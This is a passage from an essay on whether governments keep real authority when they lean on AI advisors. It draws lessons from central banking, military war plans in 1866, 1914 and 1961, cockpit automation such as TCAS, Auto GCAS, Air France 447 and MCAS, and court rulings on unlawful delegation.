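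Removing an AI advisor would be legally easier than removing Cook, because software has no right to a hearing and a government can usually end a contract. But it might be harder in practice. If Cook left, the Fed would still have its economists and the eleven other voting members of the committee that sets interest rates. A ministry that switched off its only advisor would lose most of its analysis at once.

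### What carries over to an AI advisor

Central banking is a good counterexample to premise 4, the claim that acting on an analysis you can't check is not exercising agency. A finance minister who can't check the bank's forecasts can still set the inflation target, and interest rates will then depend on her choice. If she raised the target from 2 to 4 per cent, the bank would aim for 4. Like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, she may get more of what she wants by giving up control of some later decisions.

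But economists outside a central bank can check its analysis even if the minister can't. Many of them can make their own forecasts from the same public data, and they readily say when the bank is wrong. Outsiders can also examine its senior officials' careers, speeches and voting records. By contrast, few people outside a defence ministry could see the intercepts behind a forecast of war, and an AI advisor may have no record in real crises.

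Anyone can also check whether the bank meets its goal. British inflation passed 11 per cent in 2022, and the Bank of England could not have hidden that in its reports. It later asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. The head of government has no such figure for judging her advisor, and a substitute such as response times would not measure most of what she cares about.

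Monetary policy also moves slowly enough to leave time for overruling the central bank. The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, and a change in interest rates takes many months to have its full effect. A Canadian finance minister could spend a week consulting the governor and drafting a directive without much harm. If the head of government took a week to do the same, the neighbouring army might cross the border in that time.

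Some AI advisors resemble a central bank more closely. An advisor that forecasts how much fuel the armed forces will need next year has a clear goal, works slowly enough for people to correct it, and produces figures that an outside analyst can compare with actual use. A government that relied on it could reasonably say it was delegating.

The two cases also differ in why overruling the delegate is hard. Governments make it hard to overrule a central bank to protect themselves from their own temptation to create inflation. The head of government may have no such temptation in the border crisis. Overruling her advisor is hard because she would have to act without information that her rival has, and nobody chose that difficulty or set it at a useful level. If she wants a real power to overrule, she has to make it easier to use, for example by keeping a team of analysts who have their own sources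 and can give her a second opinion before dawn.

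## General staffs: who controls when the experts hold the only plan

Like an AI advisor and unlike a central bank, a general staff formally leaves decisions to someone else. It is a body of officers who prepare for war in peacetime, so that the army is ready to move if the ruler decides to fight. Stein (2021) explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that the German General Staff gathered intelligence on foreign armies, studied past wars, and planned where the troops would assemble and what they would do next.

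No king or chancellor could have done this work. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian staff, estimated in his *Memorandum on the Possible War between Prussia and Austria* (1866) that Austria, with one railway line to Bohemia, would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men, or about 15 days fewer if Bavaria let it use the Bavarian line too. By 1914 the task was far larger. According to *Mobilization-3-Planning*, the staff scheduled 20,800 trains to the minute for the first 20 days of a war, enough to carry 2.07 million men. Officers revised the plans every year.

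### Stopping short of Vienna

Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866, and its army was soon within reach of Vienna. In the usual telling, the king and his generals wanted to march on the city, and Bismarck, the head of the Prussian government, stopped them. Much of this story comes from Bismarck's memoirs, *Gedanken und Erinnerungen*, which describe officers resenting his interference. He wrote the memoirs decades later and had good reason to exaggerate the opposition. According to *Negotiations at Nikolsburg (July 26, 1866)*, from German History in Documents and Images, the king did agonise over the peace, but because he found it hard to give up Saxony, an Austrian ally that he regarded as a legitimate trophy.

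Bismarck got his way on both points. Prussia took no land from Austria and left Saxony intact. German History in Documents and Images explains that he hoped generous terms would later attract the south German states into a larger union.

Bismarck could do this because he wanted to use the victory to negotiate peace, and he didn't need the generals to plan that. Austria was willing to negotiate, he could work out the terms himself, and an army can halt without a new railway timetable. He also had his own information that France had offered to mediate and might attack if Prussia refused, and that western Germany was almost undefended. His memoirs discuss Moltke's view of fighting France and Austria at once, so he had access to the staff's expertise, as did the people who wanted to continue the war.

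### The evening of 1 August 1914

In 1914 the chief of staff was Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time and wasn't strong enough to attack both. The younger Moltke had adapted a plan from his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen. Most of the army would go through Belgium, defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia.

For years the staff also kept a plan to send the army's main force east. In *The Schlieffen Plan* (2014), edited by Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, Annika Mombauer explains that the staff dropped it in April 1913. Moltke had concluded that France would never stay out of a war between Germany and Russia, so he saw little point in updating the eastern plan. From then on Germany had only one war plan, regardless of what caused the war.

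The Foreign Office had told Moltke years earlier that France might stay neutral. He doubted this, and he may well have been right. But once the staff stopped updating the eastern plan, his forecast also determined what Germany could do if he was wrong.

The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923) summarises the account Moltke wrote in November 1914, when he was ill and had just lost his post. Late in the afternoon of 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II sent for him. The German ambassador in London had reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality if Germany didn't attack France, and the Kaiser concluded that the whole army could march east.

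Moltke said this was impossible because nobody could suddenly turn a million men round. If the Kaiser insisted, he said, the army would be "a mere mass of armed men" without organisation or supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

The Kaiser then overruled Moltke as far as he could. His government told London that German troops would not cross the French border before 7 p.m. on 3 August, and he ordered Moltke to respect the neutrality of Luxembourg, which a German division was due to occupy the next day. Moltke went back to his room, wept, and refused to sign any orders. At 11 p.m. the Kaiser called him back to the palace. A telegram from George V had shown that the ambassador was mistaken and there was no British offer. The Kaiser told Moltke he could now do what he liked.

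The Kaiser kept his formal authority all evening, and he used it to hold back a division. But he couldn't send the army east, because nobody had arranged the trains, the food or the assembly areas. He couldn't keep it in place for long either, since Russia was already mobilising.

Moltke may have been wrong about the trains, since moving part of the army east might have been feasible. In 1925 Hermann von Staabs, a general and railway specialist, published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten*, a book on two-front deployment. According to HistoryNet, he claimed that he could have moved four armies, or a million men, to the east in ten days. The HistoryNet article is unreliable on some details, since it puts Staabs in charge of the railways in 1914, when Wilhelm Groener ran them, and implies that the eastern plan was still in force. Four armies were also only half of what the Kaiser had asked for,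 and Staabs had years to work out his answer.

The Kaiser had no way to find out that evening whether the plan could be changed. Moltke, the one expert in the room, believed it could not and, on HistoryNet's account, never asked the railway department. The Kaiser might have learned more by sending for Groener than by arguing with Moltke.

### Timetables and politicians

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables imposed the First World War on Europe's statesmen. Marc Trachtenberg disagreed in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), arguing that political leaders mobilised knowing that it would probably mean war.

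The German evidence mostly supports Trachtenberg. Mombauer quotes a December 1912 memorandum in which Moltke told the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, that attacking France would mean violating Belgian neutrality. The Kaiser had remarked during a crisis in 1908–09 that Germany would have to take Paris before it could march on Moscow. Ehlert and colleagues hold that Bethmann Hollweg deliberately risked a European war in the summer of 1914.

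German politicians could also control the generals when they wanted to. Stein points out that they kept the army smaller than the General Staff wanted and dismissed repeated calls for a preventive war. Schlieffen probably lost his job for making such a call in 1905. Politicians could set the War Ministry's officers against the General Staff's on the size of the army, but no second body of officers drew up plans for deploying the army.

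Gerhard Ritter, the German historian who published Schlieffen's memorandum in 1956, blamed the politicians more than the staff. He wrote that they had accepted the plan without contradicting it or even properly discussing its political consequences. Stein doubts Ritter's picture of a clash between statecraft and soldiering, because the politicians explicitly approved the plans and chose to submit to the military's authority on the subject.

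If they did, the Kaiser's lack of options on 1 August followed from something Germany's leaders had endorsed in advance. On the main reply to the trap argument, the march west would then seem to count as their own policy. This is convincing about Belgium, since they knew the army would go through it, but less convincing about attacking a neutral France. The Kaiser's order to march east suggests he had either forgotten the eastern plan was gone or never understood what losing it meant, so he may have approved the western plan without approving the lack of an alternative.

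The timetables limited Germany to a war that began in the west, though they didn't make it go to war. The lack of another plan probably changed little that evening, because Britain had made no offer and France would probably have joined Russia anyway. But if the offer had been real, the Kaiser couldn't have acted on it as he wanted.

### Kennedy's fourteen options

In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Kennedy on their plan for nuclear war. The briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), describes 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union and its allies, including China. The plan's 14 options differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare. They ranged from immediately launching forces carrying 1,685 weapons to launching forces carrying 3,267 after at least 14 hours of preparation.

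Kennedy could hold back some of the attack, for example by sparing most targets in Eastern Europe or ordering no direct attacks on cities. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that this carried "grave risks", because later bombers relied on earlier strikes to clear the way. Nobody could quickly rework the plan once the president had ordered it. Sparing the cities would also achieve little, because many of the roughly 800 military aiming points were near cities and the fallout would still kill millions.

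The Joint Chiefs had a serious argument against adding options. A Soviet attack would wreck communications and headquarters, and officers might fail to carry out anything complicated, so having more plans might leave a president with none that worked.

Kennedy's own staff had already started on an alternative. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, argued that the plan might not suit the Berlin crisis. He proposed preparing a small surprise attack on the few Soviet missiles that could reach the United States. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, then sent the Joint Chiefs a list of questions on 19 September that reflected the president's concerns. One was whether an attack could leave out China, which the plan would have bombed even if it had stayed out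 of the war.

General Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied in October that flexibility was desirable, but that too few American weapons would survive a Soviet strike for a president to keep many in reserve. He suggested that the next plan would be more flexible. Burr concludes that Kennedy had no military alternative to a massive attack, and that even the options in the next plan involved massive use of nuclear weapons.

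Asking good questions therefore changed little at first. In January 1974 President Nixon signed a directive telling the military to prepare much more limited strikes, and a revised plan took effect two years later. Presidents recovered some choice by changing what the experts had to prepare, but it took more than a decade. It isn't obvious that having more choice made anyone safer, since a president who has a small nuclear strike available may be more willing to order one.

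In 1961 Kennedy's best alternative to the war plan was to negotiate. He and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, were exchanging private letters in search of a settlement, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline on Berlin. Like Bismarck in 1866, Kennedy had an option that didn't depend on a plan from the generals.

### What makes an alternative live

A live alternative is another course of action that the principal could carry out in the time available. Someone must have thought of it and prepared for it, the principal must know about it, and its result must be different. Marching east was not a live alternative for the Kaiser because the preparations had not been made. Kennedy could have ordered an attack that spared the cities, but its results would have differed so little from those of an attack that didn't that it hardly gave him a choice. The number of options is therefore a poor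 measure of a leader's control. An AI advisor could offer the head of government ten ways of closing the strait that would all have much the same result.

Lacking an alternative is a different problem from lacking information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal loses real authority because she doesn't know what the projects are worth. Suppose instead she knows that going east is worth 10 to her, going west 4, and standing still −20. If her staff have prepared only the western plan, she goes west. She still has the right to refuse, but refusing would leave her 24 points worse off than going west. More explanation from her staff wouldn't help, because she already knows what each option is worth.

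The trap argument is about analysis that people can't check, so it doesn't cover this danger. A head of government might see exactly where her advisor had gone wrong and still have to follow its plan because no other was ready. This problem is easier to fix than ignorance, though. She can't learn to read radio intercepts before dawn, but in a quiet year she can order a second plan that moves only the aircraft nearest the border, supply the airfields they would fly to with fuel and ground crews, and have the air force rehearse the plan.

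Preparing a second plan used to take a lot of work. *Mobilization-3-Planning* describes German staff officers working through their units' mobilisation calendars alone, because the contents were too secret to share with clerks. An AI advisor might draft another timetable in minutes. Used this way, it could give a government more workable plans to choose from than a human staff could, although people would still have to stock the airfields.

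An AI planner is harder to replace than a human one. When the attack on France failed in September 1914, the Kaiser gave Moltke's job to Erich von Falkenhayn, another general who knew the work. Kennedy chose Taylor, a former head of the US Army, to advise him on the Joint Chiefs' recommendations. Officers like these had the expertise to question a plan and, if necessary, write a new one. If an AI advisor plans far better than any human, a government may have nobody who can do either.

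## Autopilots and collision warnings: when the rule is to obey the machine

When a collision warning sounds in an airliner, the pilot still controls the aircraft. But international rules require her to follow the warning immediately, even though she has no time to check it. According to premise 4 of the trap argument, she stops exercising agency when she obeys.

### Matching instructions for two aircraft

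The warning comes from TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a 2002 collision, describes the system. A computer on each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and each transponder replies with its aircraft's altitude. Every second, the computer recalculates the time until the aircraft are closest to each other.

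If two aircraft at cruising height are going to pass too close, both crews hear "traffic, traffic" up to 48 seconds beforehand. They should look for the other aircraft but not change course yet. With about 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilot should switch off the autopilot within five seconds and climb at 1,500 feet a minute, which gains 750 feet in half a minute.

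The two computers coordinate their advisories, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". Neither crew can see the other's advisory. A resolution advisory is in effect an order, although a human still has to carry it out.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One was a Tupolev taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots. A controller in Zurich was handling the area alone, at two screens with different radio frequencies, while his colleague rested. Technical work had left him without an on-screen conflict alert and, for several minutes, without direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him.

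He told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, its crew heard "climb, climb" from TCAS, and the Boeing's crew heard "descend, descend". The Tupolev's captain had already ordered the descent. A copilot with no duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advisories, then repeated his instruction. He also missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending because of TCAS. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

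The controller's instruction came late, but the BFU concluded that it would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, since the Boeing would then have stayed level. The two TCAS advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A pilot deciding whether to obey TCAS therefore has to consider both how reliable it is and what the other pilot will do. She can know what the other pilot will do only from a rule that both of them learned beforehand.

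TCAS can reverse its advisories if a crew flies the wrong way, but on this occasion it didn't. One condition for a reversal was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the two aircraft were descending at almost the same height and rate. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent ones would have made pilots distrust the system.

### What the crews had learned

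FlightGlobal reported that both crews had followed their own countries' standard procedures, but the Tupolev's manual was less clear than that suggests. The BFU quotes one passage that ranks following the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and another that prohibits any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

The international guidance was also inconsistent. In 1997 ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, had circulated training objectives under which pilots should follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. But its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's pilots had passed courses on TCAS, but their airline had no simulator for practising responses to it, and according to the airline they had never received a real advisory. Aviation authorities had in a sense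 endorsed obedience to TCAS, but they had not made this clear to a captain who had seconds to choose between TCAS and the controller.

There had been an earlier warning in January 2001, when two large jets nearly collided over Japan. Investigators published their report on that incident eleven days after the Überlingen disaster. In both cases, a controller had contradicted TCAS and a crew had flown the opposite way to its advisory, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked governments in August 2002 to correct their manuals urgently. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions*.

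ICAO's amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* require pilots to follow a resolution advisory from the collision avoidance system immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence.

The clause about the pilot's full authority is still there. It is compatible with a duty to obey if she uses that authority only when she knows something that TCAS doesn't take into account, such as that her aircraft is about to stall. Seeing another aircraft isn't a good enough reason to disobey, because it may not be the one that triggered the advisory. BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but pointed out that she has no better basis for it than TCAS can give her. Under Raz's account of justified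 deference, that is a good reason to obey.

The officials who wrote the rule made the main decision, but the pilot who follows it also exercises agency. She wants to avoid a collision as much as they do, she can refuse an advisory if she has a good reason, and she has learned when the system doesn't work. ICAO expects her to know, for example, that TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet and can't detect an aircraft without a transponder. She can't check a particular advisory, but by following it she carries out a decision she has good reason to share, so premise 4 is wrong about her.

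### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2013. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes over at almost the last moment, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

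In 2016 *Aviation Week* published a cockpit video of a trainee who blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. His jet dived towards the ground and then pulled up automatically as his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The trainee couldn't decide anything during the dive, but the system did what he would have wanted when he took off.

The system is designed to take over late because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A pilot who knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up before the system acts, so it rarely interferes with her. If it does, she may know something the map doesn't show, so it makes sense to let her overrule it. An unconscious pilot can't overrule it by mistake, but the arrangement is less reliable for a pilot who is awake and has lost track of which way is up.

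By May 2020 Auto GCAS had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, according to a count by the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reproduced in Defence Blog. The count doesn't measure how often the system acted needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test squadron was still trying out fixes for problems found in service, so the air force was at least looking for failures.

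### Control that came back too suddenly

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Flight Safety Foundation describes how the Airbus's flight control system, as designed, rejected the unreliable data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

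When the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447, the captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. The one at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. French investigators attributed his excessive inputs to the startle effect and emotional shock of the disconnection, Flight Safety Foundation reports. Less than a minute after the disconnection, the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly safely, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

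The copilots had full control of the aircraft, but neither had trained to fly it by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which gives a nose angle and engine setting that keep the aircraft safe while the pilots work out what has gone wrong. Pilots who leave most of the flying to an autopilot can also lose some of the manual skill they need when it disconnects.

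The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the system to treat as valid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose. Lowering the nose was correct, but it seemed to bring the stall back.

A handback is usable only if the person who takes over has enough time, can tell what has failed, has practised taking over, and can do something simple and safe while she works out the rest. The Air France crew had more than four minutes before they hit the water, but that was too little for people who didn't understand what was happening. If the head of government lost confidence in her advisor at three in the morning, her staff could be in a similar position. They would do better with a standing order they had rehearsed without the advisor, such as keeping aircrews on alert and leaving the strait open until someone had studied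 the original reports.

### A function that pilots hadn't heard of

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one operated by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a function called MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. If the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

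The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS repeated it a few seconds later. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

Those pilots had agreed to fly a 737 MAX, but they can't have endorsed MCAS. Even the regulator's approval may have rested on outdated information. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most MCAS could move the stabiliser, but on the finished aircraft MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees each time it activated. A government could face the same problem if it approved an AI advisor after careful tests and the supplier then updated the system without telling anyone what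 had changed.

Even pilots who knew about MCAS and could switch it off needed a workable way to fly the aircraft afterwards. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They didn't know about MCAS either, but with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines to respond to the fault the same way. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power, but the aircraft was going so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

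### What an advisor on strategy lacks

Obeying TCAS is reasonable because it has one narrow task, regulators have certified it for known conditions, and there is a long record of how it fails. Pilots also know what it does and can keep flying after disengaging from it. An AI advisor on strategy could have some, but not all, of these features.

TCAS only has to keep aircraft apart, which everyone on board wants, while the advisor in the border crisis has to weigh a war against the loss of a strait, a choice on which reasonable ministers disagree. TCAS also shuts down if it loses its altimeter data. An AI advisor can produce a confident recommendation in a crisis unlike any its developers tested, and the head of government may have no sign that the recommendation is unreliable.

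The biggest difference is that investigators can tell whether TCAS works, because aircraft come close to each other often enough and they learn enough from each near miss. Engineers can also test changes in realistic simulations. In one evaluation, ICAO found that a newer system would make near mid-air collisions about 20 per cent less likely. IATA, the airlines' association, and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, also publish guidance on using flight data to check whether crews comply with TCAS instructions.

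A government has far fewer border crises to learn from. If its advisor made no serious mistakes in 300 similar crises, the government could be 95 per cent confident that the advisor's rate of serious mistakes was below 1 per cent. After only ten such crises, it could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 26 per cent. Both figures depend on someone recognising any mistakes, which is hard if the aircraft disperse and no attack comes. Invented crises would provide more trials, but the people who write them have to decide how the neighbour would react, which is often what the government most needs to know.

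Disclosure is easier to obtain, because a government can require its supplier to report known faults and announce every update. But developers of AI systems often can't explain why a model recommended one option over another, whereas Boeing's engineers could have explained exactly when MCAS would act. Switching off an AI advisor is also easy, but it does a government little good if its staff can't take over.

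The border crisis lacks two features of TCAS. First, the two aircraft's computers work together to keep both crews alive. Rival governments' advisors have no such link, so each might recommend a precaution that looks to the other side like preparation for an attack. Second, pilots have extremely little time. With 35 seconds left, a pilot who stops to think is more likely to cause a collision than prevent one. The head of government has three hours, and if she had to obey her advisor immediately, she would lose the chance to telephone her counterpart.

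Some military tasks are much closer to collision avoidance. For example, an AI system could assign each aircraft to an airfield when the air force disperses. The air force could rehearse this hundreds of times in a quiet year, and everyone would see if two aircraft arrived at the same runway at once. It could then reasonably order its staff to follow the assignments without argument. It can't rehearse closing the strait this way because it can't find out beforehand what the neighbour would do.

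## How courts tell delegation from abdication

A pilot who obeys a collision warning is following regulators' instructions, but a minister who signs whatever an adviser recommends may be breaking the law, because legislatures often give a decision to a particular official and expect that official to make it. Judges have therefore heard many complaints that the wrong person made a decision because the person with formal authority relied on someone else's judgment.

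### Two cents on a pound of barium dioxide

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which may not pass it on. But Congress can't foresee every detail, so judges have had to decide how much it may leave to others. The test they still use dates from the Supreme Court's *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928). Congress had set the import duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, at four cents a pound. It had also told the president to adjust duties to make up the difference in production costs between the United States and the main competing country, though he couldn't change any duty by more than half. In 1924, after an advisory body called the Tariff Commission had investigated, President Coolidge raised the duty to six cents, the most the law allowed. An importer objected that Congress had given away its power to tax.

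The justices upheld the extra two cents. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow, and that equalising costs was clear enough. He added that the commission did not fix duties itself, because the president reached his own conclusion after it had finished. Taft didn't examine how closely Coolidge had looked at the commission's figures.

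Coolidge's mandate had a goal, a scope and a numerical limit. Judges have also accepted much vaguer instructions, such as to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates. The *Harvard Law Review*'s commentary *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) counts only two times the Supreme Court has struck down a statute for delegating too much power, both in 1935. The Court expects clearer guidance when the power is greater. Even so, a government might pass this lenient test by telling its AI advisor to serve the national interest, although the advisor would then be choosing most of the goals.

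### A regulator that rarely changed the figures

The complaint in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was that the commission approved everything its adviser sent it, which nobody had claimed about the president in the barium case. The commission, or FCC, makes telephone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private non-profit company, owned by an association of telephone companies, estimates how much the fund will need. The FCC reviews the estimate and publishes the share that companies must pay, which takes effect if the FCC makes no change within 14 days. The share was 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that the private company was really setting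 the charge.

In *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, a federal appeals court ruled against the FCC by nine votes to seven. Oldham (2024) wrote for the majority that the FCC only rubber-stamped the company's figure. The FCC had never made a substantive revision before the lawsuit and had no documented process for checking the company's work. It claimed to have made three changes, but one rounded 0.09044 up to 0.091 because some telephone companies' computers couldn't handle five decimal places, and the FCC hadn't initiated the other two.

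The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that an agency may take recommendations from a private body as long as the agency keeps the power to decide. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, writes the rules it works under, and reconsiders its actions from scratch if anyone complains. The company may not make policy and has to ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear. As for rubber-stamping, Kagan thought it irrelevant how often the FCC revised the figures, because they could not take effect without its approval, "regardless of how freely given".

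Her main reason was that nobody can tell what a high approval rate means. The FCC might not be paying attention, or it might be settling disagreements with the company in private, since former commissioners said the company shared its projections informally beforehand. Or the FCC's rules might define the company's task so tightly that they leave little to dispute. A finance minister's unused power to overrule a central bank is ambiguous in the same way.

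This is a good argument against counting revisions, but it still matters what FCC staff did with the estimates. Someone could find out whether they reworked them or sent any back in draft. Kagan described the review that the FCC's rules provide for, while Oldham wanted to know what its staff actually did. The lack of any documented check is better evidence about that than the number of revisions.

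Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, left the private company's role undecided. He thought Congress had already given away its power to tax by setting neither a rate nor a cap on the total. The charge had risen from under 4 per cent of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025 under the same statute. He conceded that shrinking revenue explained part of the rise, but the fund's spending had also nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation.

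The majority said the statute contained a limit, because it allowed the FCC to collect only what was "sufficient" for particular services to particular people. Kagan added that, on the challengers' view, a $5 trillion cap would be constitutional but strict limits without a number would not. Gorsuch replied that even an absurd cap would help, because every member of Congress would have to explain it to voters.

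A government writing a mandate for an AI advisor has a similar choice. If it tells the advisor to recommend whatever precautions are sufficient, the advisor has to judge what is sufficient. If it tells the advisor to move no more than forty aircraft, a junior officer can check compliance, but forty may be the wrong number.

Consumers' Research has since raised other objections (2025) and filed a further court brief in April (2026). One of the 2025 objections is that the company and the carriers have a financial interest in the outcome. Gorsuch had noticed the same conflict, since most of the company's directors represent groups that gain from a larger fund. This seems more serious than rubber-stamping alone, which does little harm in Aghion and Tirole's model when interests agree.

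Under Kagan's test, the head of government in the border crisis is plainly still in charge, because her advisor can't move any aircraft without her signature. It doesn't matter that she would have signed the opposite order just as readily. American judges would probably be even less inclined to intervene here than they were over telephone charges. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that limits on delegation are even weaker in national security and foreign affairs, and *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* notes that Gorsuch also sees fewer problems there. But both justices were discussing what Congress may delegate to a president, and neither was considering a president who delegates to a machine.

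### A minister who gave his colleague a veto

English courts have a rule against acting under dictation. When Parliament gives an official a decision to make, she must make it herself and may not simply do what somebody else wants.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel on good farmland. The local authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing, who dismissed the appeal. He explained that his policy was to refuse mineral working on such land whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected, as he had here. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. The Minister of Housing was free to have a policy and to consult his colleague, but by treating the colleague's objection as a veto, he had let the Minister of Agriculture decide an appeal that he should have decided himself.

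The Minister of Housing could have overruled that objection, which would have been enough for Kagan. Willis looked instead at what had decided the appeal, which was easy to establish because the minister had put it in writing. If the minister had still treated the objection as a veto but sent a letter weighing the gravel against the crops, the company would have had a much harder time proving that the veto had decided the appeal.

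The case is awkward for the main reply to the trap argument. The minister had decided in advance that someone else's judgment would settle a class of later decisions, and the judge held that those decisions were not the minister's own. But English law allows some arrangements of this sort. The Audit Commission, which then graded English councils, planned to lower a council's overall grade if a separate social care inspectorate rated it badly enough. Ealing, a London council, challenged this in 2005. The first judge referred to the gravel case, according to vLex's *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, but the Court of Appeal found no unlawful delegation.

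One way to reconcile the two cases is to look at what each body had to decide. The Audit Commission had to design a grading system, including how much the social care rating should count. The Minister of Housing had to consider each appeal on its merits, but under his policy they stopped mattering as soon as his colleague objected. On this reading, a head of government whose job is to set the rules for alerts may tie them to an AI advisor's forecast. If her job is to decide tonight whether to close the strait, a standing policy of following the advisor's recommendation would look more like the gravel case.

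### Directors who didn't ask where the price came from

Company directors routinely rely on bank valuations and engineers' reports that few of them could redo. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, which applies to many large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or on outside experts. Directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. So the law lets directors judge the source instead of the analysis, which Wolff thought an autonomous person could not do.

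*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows where that protection ends. In September 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. The shares were trading below $40, so the price looked generous. But the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested that price to the buyer himself, and nobody had studied what the company was worth. The directors listened to him for twenty minutes, did not read the merger agreement, and never asked how he had arrived at $55.

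Delaware's Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the directors had been grossly negligent. Section 141(e) did not protect them, because a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and Van Gorkom's talk was not based on a valuation. The dissenting judges thought that experienced directors who had known the company for years could recognise a good offer without a consultant's study.

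The directors could have rejected the sale, but the judges looked at what they had done before accepting it. If the directors had spent a week on a proper valuation and then approved the same price, they would not have been liable, even if the price was too low. This test is more demanding than Kagan's, but a board can satisfy it with paperwork. After the ruling, boards became more eager to buy written opinions from investment banks that a price was fair, and a bank that hopes for more business has some reason to call it fair. In 1986 Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did, so the rule now rarely costs a director money.

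It isn't clear how section 141(e) applies to AI advisors. The statute protects reliance on a "person", and software isn't one, so directors would probably have to say they relied on the officer who presented the software's results. They would also need some reason to think the system was competent to answer that kind of question.

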